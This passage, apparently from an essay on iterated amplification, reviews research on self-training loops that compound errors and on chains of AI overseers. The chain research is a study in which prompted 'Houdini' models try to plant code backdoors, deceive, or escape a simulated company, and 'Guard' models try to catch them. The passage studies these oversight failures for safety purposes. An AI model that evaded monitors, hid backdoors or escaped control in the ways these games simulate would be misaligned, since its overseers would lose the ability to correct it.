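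*Compositional Self-Improvement* (Shin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) came closer to amplification by using answers to parts of a problem. In each round, a plan splits a harder problem into parts, the model answers them, and a rule combines the answers. The model then trains to give the combined answer directly. The researchers supply the plan and usually the rule, so they do the part of H's job that the 2018 program did.

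On three small tasks, this extended what the networks could do well beyond their first training problems. It also failed in three different ways.

In the first task, the network had to find a route through a row of rooms, and errors in single rooms limited its progress. A network that solved 99.4% of single rooms averaged 80.9% on rows of 2 to 13 rooms after twelve rounds. One that started at 79.9% reached only 19.4%.

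The joining rule was also sometimes wrong. To add 1160 and 2245, it adds 11 to 22 and 60 to 45, then writes the results side by side as 33105, but the right answer is 3405. Training on these answers helped at first and then did damage. Filtering out every problem with a carry between blocks restored progress, and the network still learned to solve such problems, perhaps because it had seen carries inside blocks.

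The last task was to find the longest run of one repeated digit. The rule compares the longest runs in two shorter strings and keeps the longer one, so it misses a run that crosses the join. A filter can remove those cases, but then no training answer contains a run longer than the runs in the parts. Accuracy fell almost to zero when a run across the join was three digits longer than any run in either part. Because such runs are rare, overall accuracy was still high. Stricter filtering can't fix this because the network needs the missing examples.

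Let ε be the probability that at least one part has a wrong answer, and let ξ be the probability that the joined answer would be wrong even if every part were right. Shin and colleagues prove that the share ρ of wrong training answers satisfies

$$\rho \le \epsilon + \xi.$$

The tree equation in the section on small errors assumed that H never makes mistakes, so it set ξ to zero. Better distillation can reduce ε but not ξ. The damage from ε also depends on whether errors coincide. If ten parts are each right 90% of the time and any error spoils the result, the combined answer is right 90% of the time when the errors always coincide, but could never be right if no two errors do.

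Joined answers are better training material than the model's direct answers whenever ε + ξ is below the error rate of those direct answers. Guaranteeing that the trained model improves requires a stronger condition, because the proved bound on its error is 2ρ plus terms for limited data and imperfect training.

The same pattern appeared in language models. Qwen3.5-2B learned to write chains of two to four computer commands by joining commands it had written separately. On chains of two to six commands, it was right 88% of the time when all the commands had appeared in its training chains, but only 46% of the time when none had, even though it had practised each command alone.

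For questions that need several facts in sequence, people had already written the subquestions. In the first round, joining the answers to these subquestions gave the right final answer 45% of the time for the smallest model and 65% for the largest. Training on the joined answers improved all three models in this test, while training on answers to the undivided questions achieved little. Splitting questions can therefore give a model better answers to train on, even when many of them are wrong.

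### Errors that a filter can't see

A filter removes only the errors it can detect. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) models this by tracking detectable errors and blind errors separately. Each round corrects a share of the detectable errors, but the blind errors pass the filter and enter the training data as correct answers.

Suppose that 20% of answers contain detectable errors and 5% contain blind ones. Each round halves the detectable errors, while training on the blind ones makes them 10% more common:

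| Round | Detectable | Blind | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0% | 5.0% | 25.0% |
| 2 | 5.0% | 6.1% | 11.1% |
| 4 | 1.3% | 7.3% | 8.6% |
| 6 | 0.3% | 8.9% | 9.2% |
| 8 | 0.1% | 10.7% | 10.8% |

The total falls for four rounds and then rises. A developer who measured only the errors the filter catches would see steady improvement throughout. Blind errors can't keep growing at this rate forever, and in a more realistic version of the model they level off at a higher fixed point. This example also leaves out a feature of the original model, in which corrections can spread to some blind errors.

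A student may not inherit all of its teacher's errors. In *Accuracy Is Not Value*, Li and Cai (2026) prove that, for a class of simple linear learners, the student copies errors it can represent and filters out those it can't. In one example, two sets of teachers have the same average squared error, 5, but the student's error is 3 with one set and 6 with the other. The amplified system's error rate alone is therefore not enough to predict how wrong the next model will be. Large language models can represent many patterns, including systematic mistakes, so this filtering may remove few of the errors that matter.

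Training on partly wrong answers can still help if an outside check is available. In another experiment by Shin and colleagues, a network had to apply five operations to a string of letters. With reinforcement learning alone, it never found a correct answer and so received no reward. After a short period of training on joined answers, only 77% of which were right, it found enough correct solutions for reinforcement learning to work. The reward was based on the true answers, which H doesn't have for the questions that iterated amplification is meant to reach.

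### Chains of AI overseers

In iterated amplification, H and the current model also have to supervise a stronger successor. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) studies a simpler chain called nested scalable oversight. A trusted model oversees a stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next.

Engels and colleagues first studied single links in the chain, where one model oversees another. In four games, one model played a Guard that tries to keep control and another played a Houdini that tries to defeat it. They converted the results into Elo ratings, the system used in chess, where a player 400 points behind has about a 9% chance of winning. Each model received separate ratings as a Guard and as a Houdini. They then fitted lines showing how these ratings rise with general ability, measured by each model's public rating on Chatbot Arena,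 a site that ranks chatbots.

From these lines, they estimated how often a whole chain would succeed if the final Houdini were 400 points above the first Guard in general ability:

| Game | What the Guard must do | Success of the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | As a group of villagers, find the hidden killer among them | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is defending the true answer | 51.7% |
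| Backdoor Code | Detect malicious behaviour hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

Debate looks much better than the other games, but a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time. The estimates already use the best number of steps for each game, and they generally get worse as the gap widens.

More steps make each gap smaller but add another place to fail, because every Guard in the chain must win. Suppose Guard and Houdini ratings both rise one point for each point of general ability. Let L be the Guard's lead over a Houdini of equal ability, and let D be the total gap in general ability. With n equal steps, the formula of Engels and colleagues becomes

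$$p(n) = \left(1 + 10^{(D/n - L)/400}\right)^{-n}.$$

For D = 400:

| Steps | L = 0 | L = 400 | L = 800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 50% | 90.9% |
| 2 | 5.8% | 58% | 94.0% |
| 3 | 3.2% | 56% | 93.8% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 48% | 92.4% |
| 10 | 0.03% | 31% | 88.2% |

Engels and colleagues prove that a single step is best for every gap when the Guard has no lead. With a large lead, a few steps help but many hurt. A chain of very small steps will almost certainly fail eventually, because a Guard sometimes loses even to an opponent of equal ability.

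The four games differ from this example because the two kinds of rating rise at different speeds. In Mafia, Debate and Wargames, Guards gain more from general ability than Houdinis do, so the best number of steps increases with the gap. In Backdoor Code, Houdinis gain more, and two steps are best only for a middle range of gaps. The stronger Houdinis in that game were more likely to write backdoors that worked, but they didn't hide them better.

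The percentages are rough. The models' general ratings ranged from 1103 to 1377, a spread of 274 points, so any estimate for a 400-point gap extrapolates the fitted lines beyond the data. The models were those available in early 2025, and they behaved deceptively because they were prompted to. The calculation multiplies the chances of success at each step as if the steps were independent, but a weakness that one Guard passes to the next could make several steps fail together.

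Engels and colleagues didn't train any model in these games, so they didn't test the handover from one overseer to the next. A Houdini that loses is supposed to become a trusted Guard, but being caught doesn't change what it will try next time, so developers would still have to correct it and check that the correction worked.

The games, like the loops that train models on their own answers, don't measure whether the overseer's values are preserved. A Guard could catch every backdoor and still approve a transit planner that gives waiting time half the weight H would give it.
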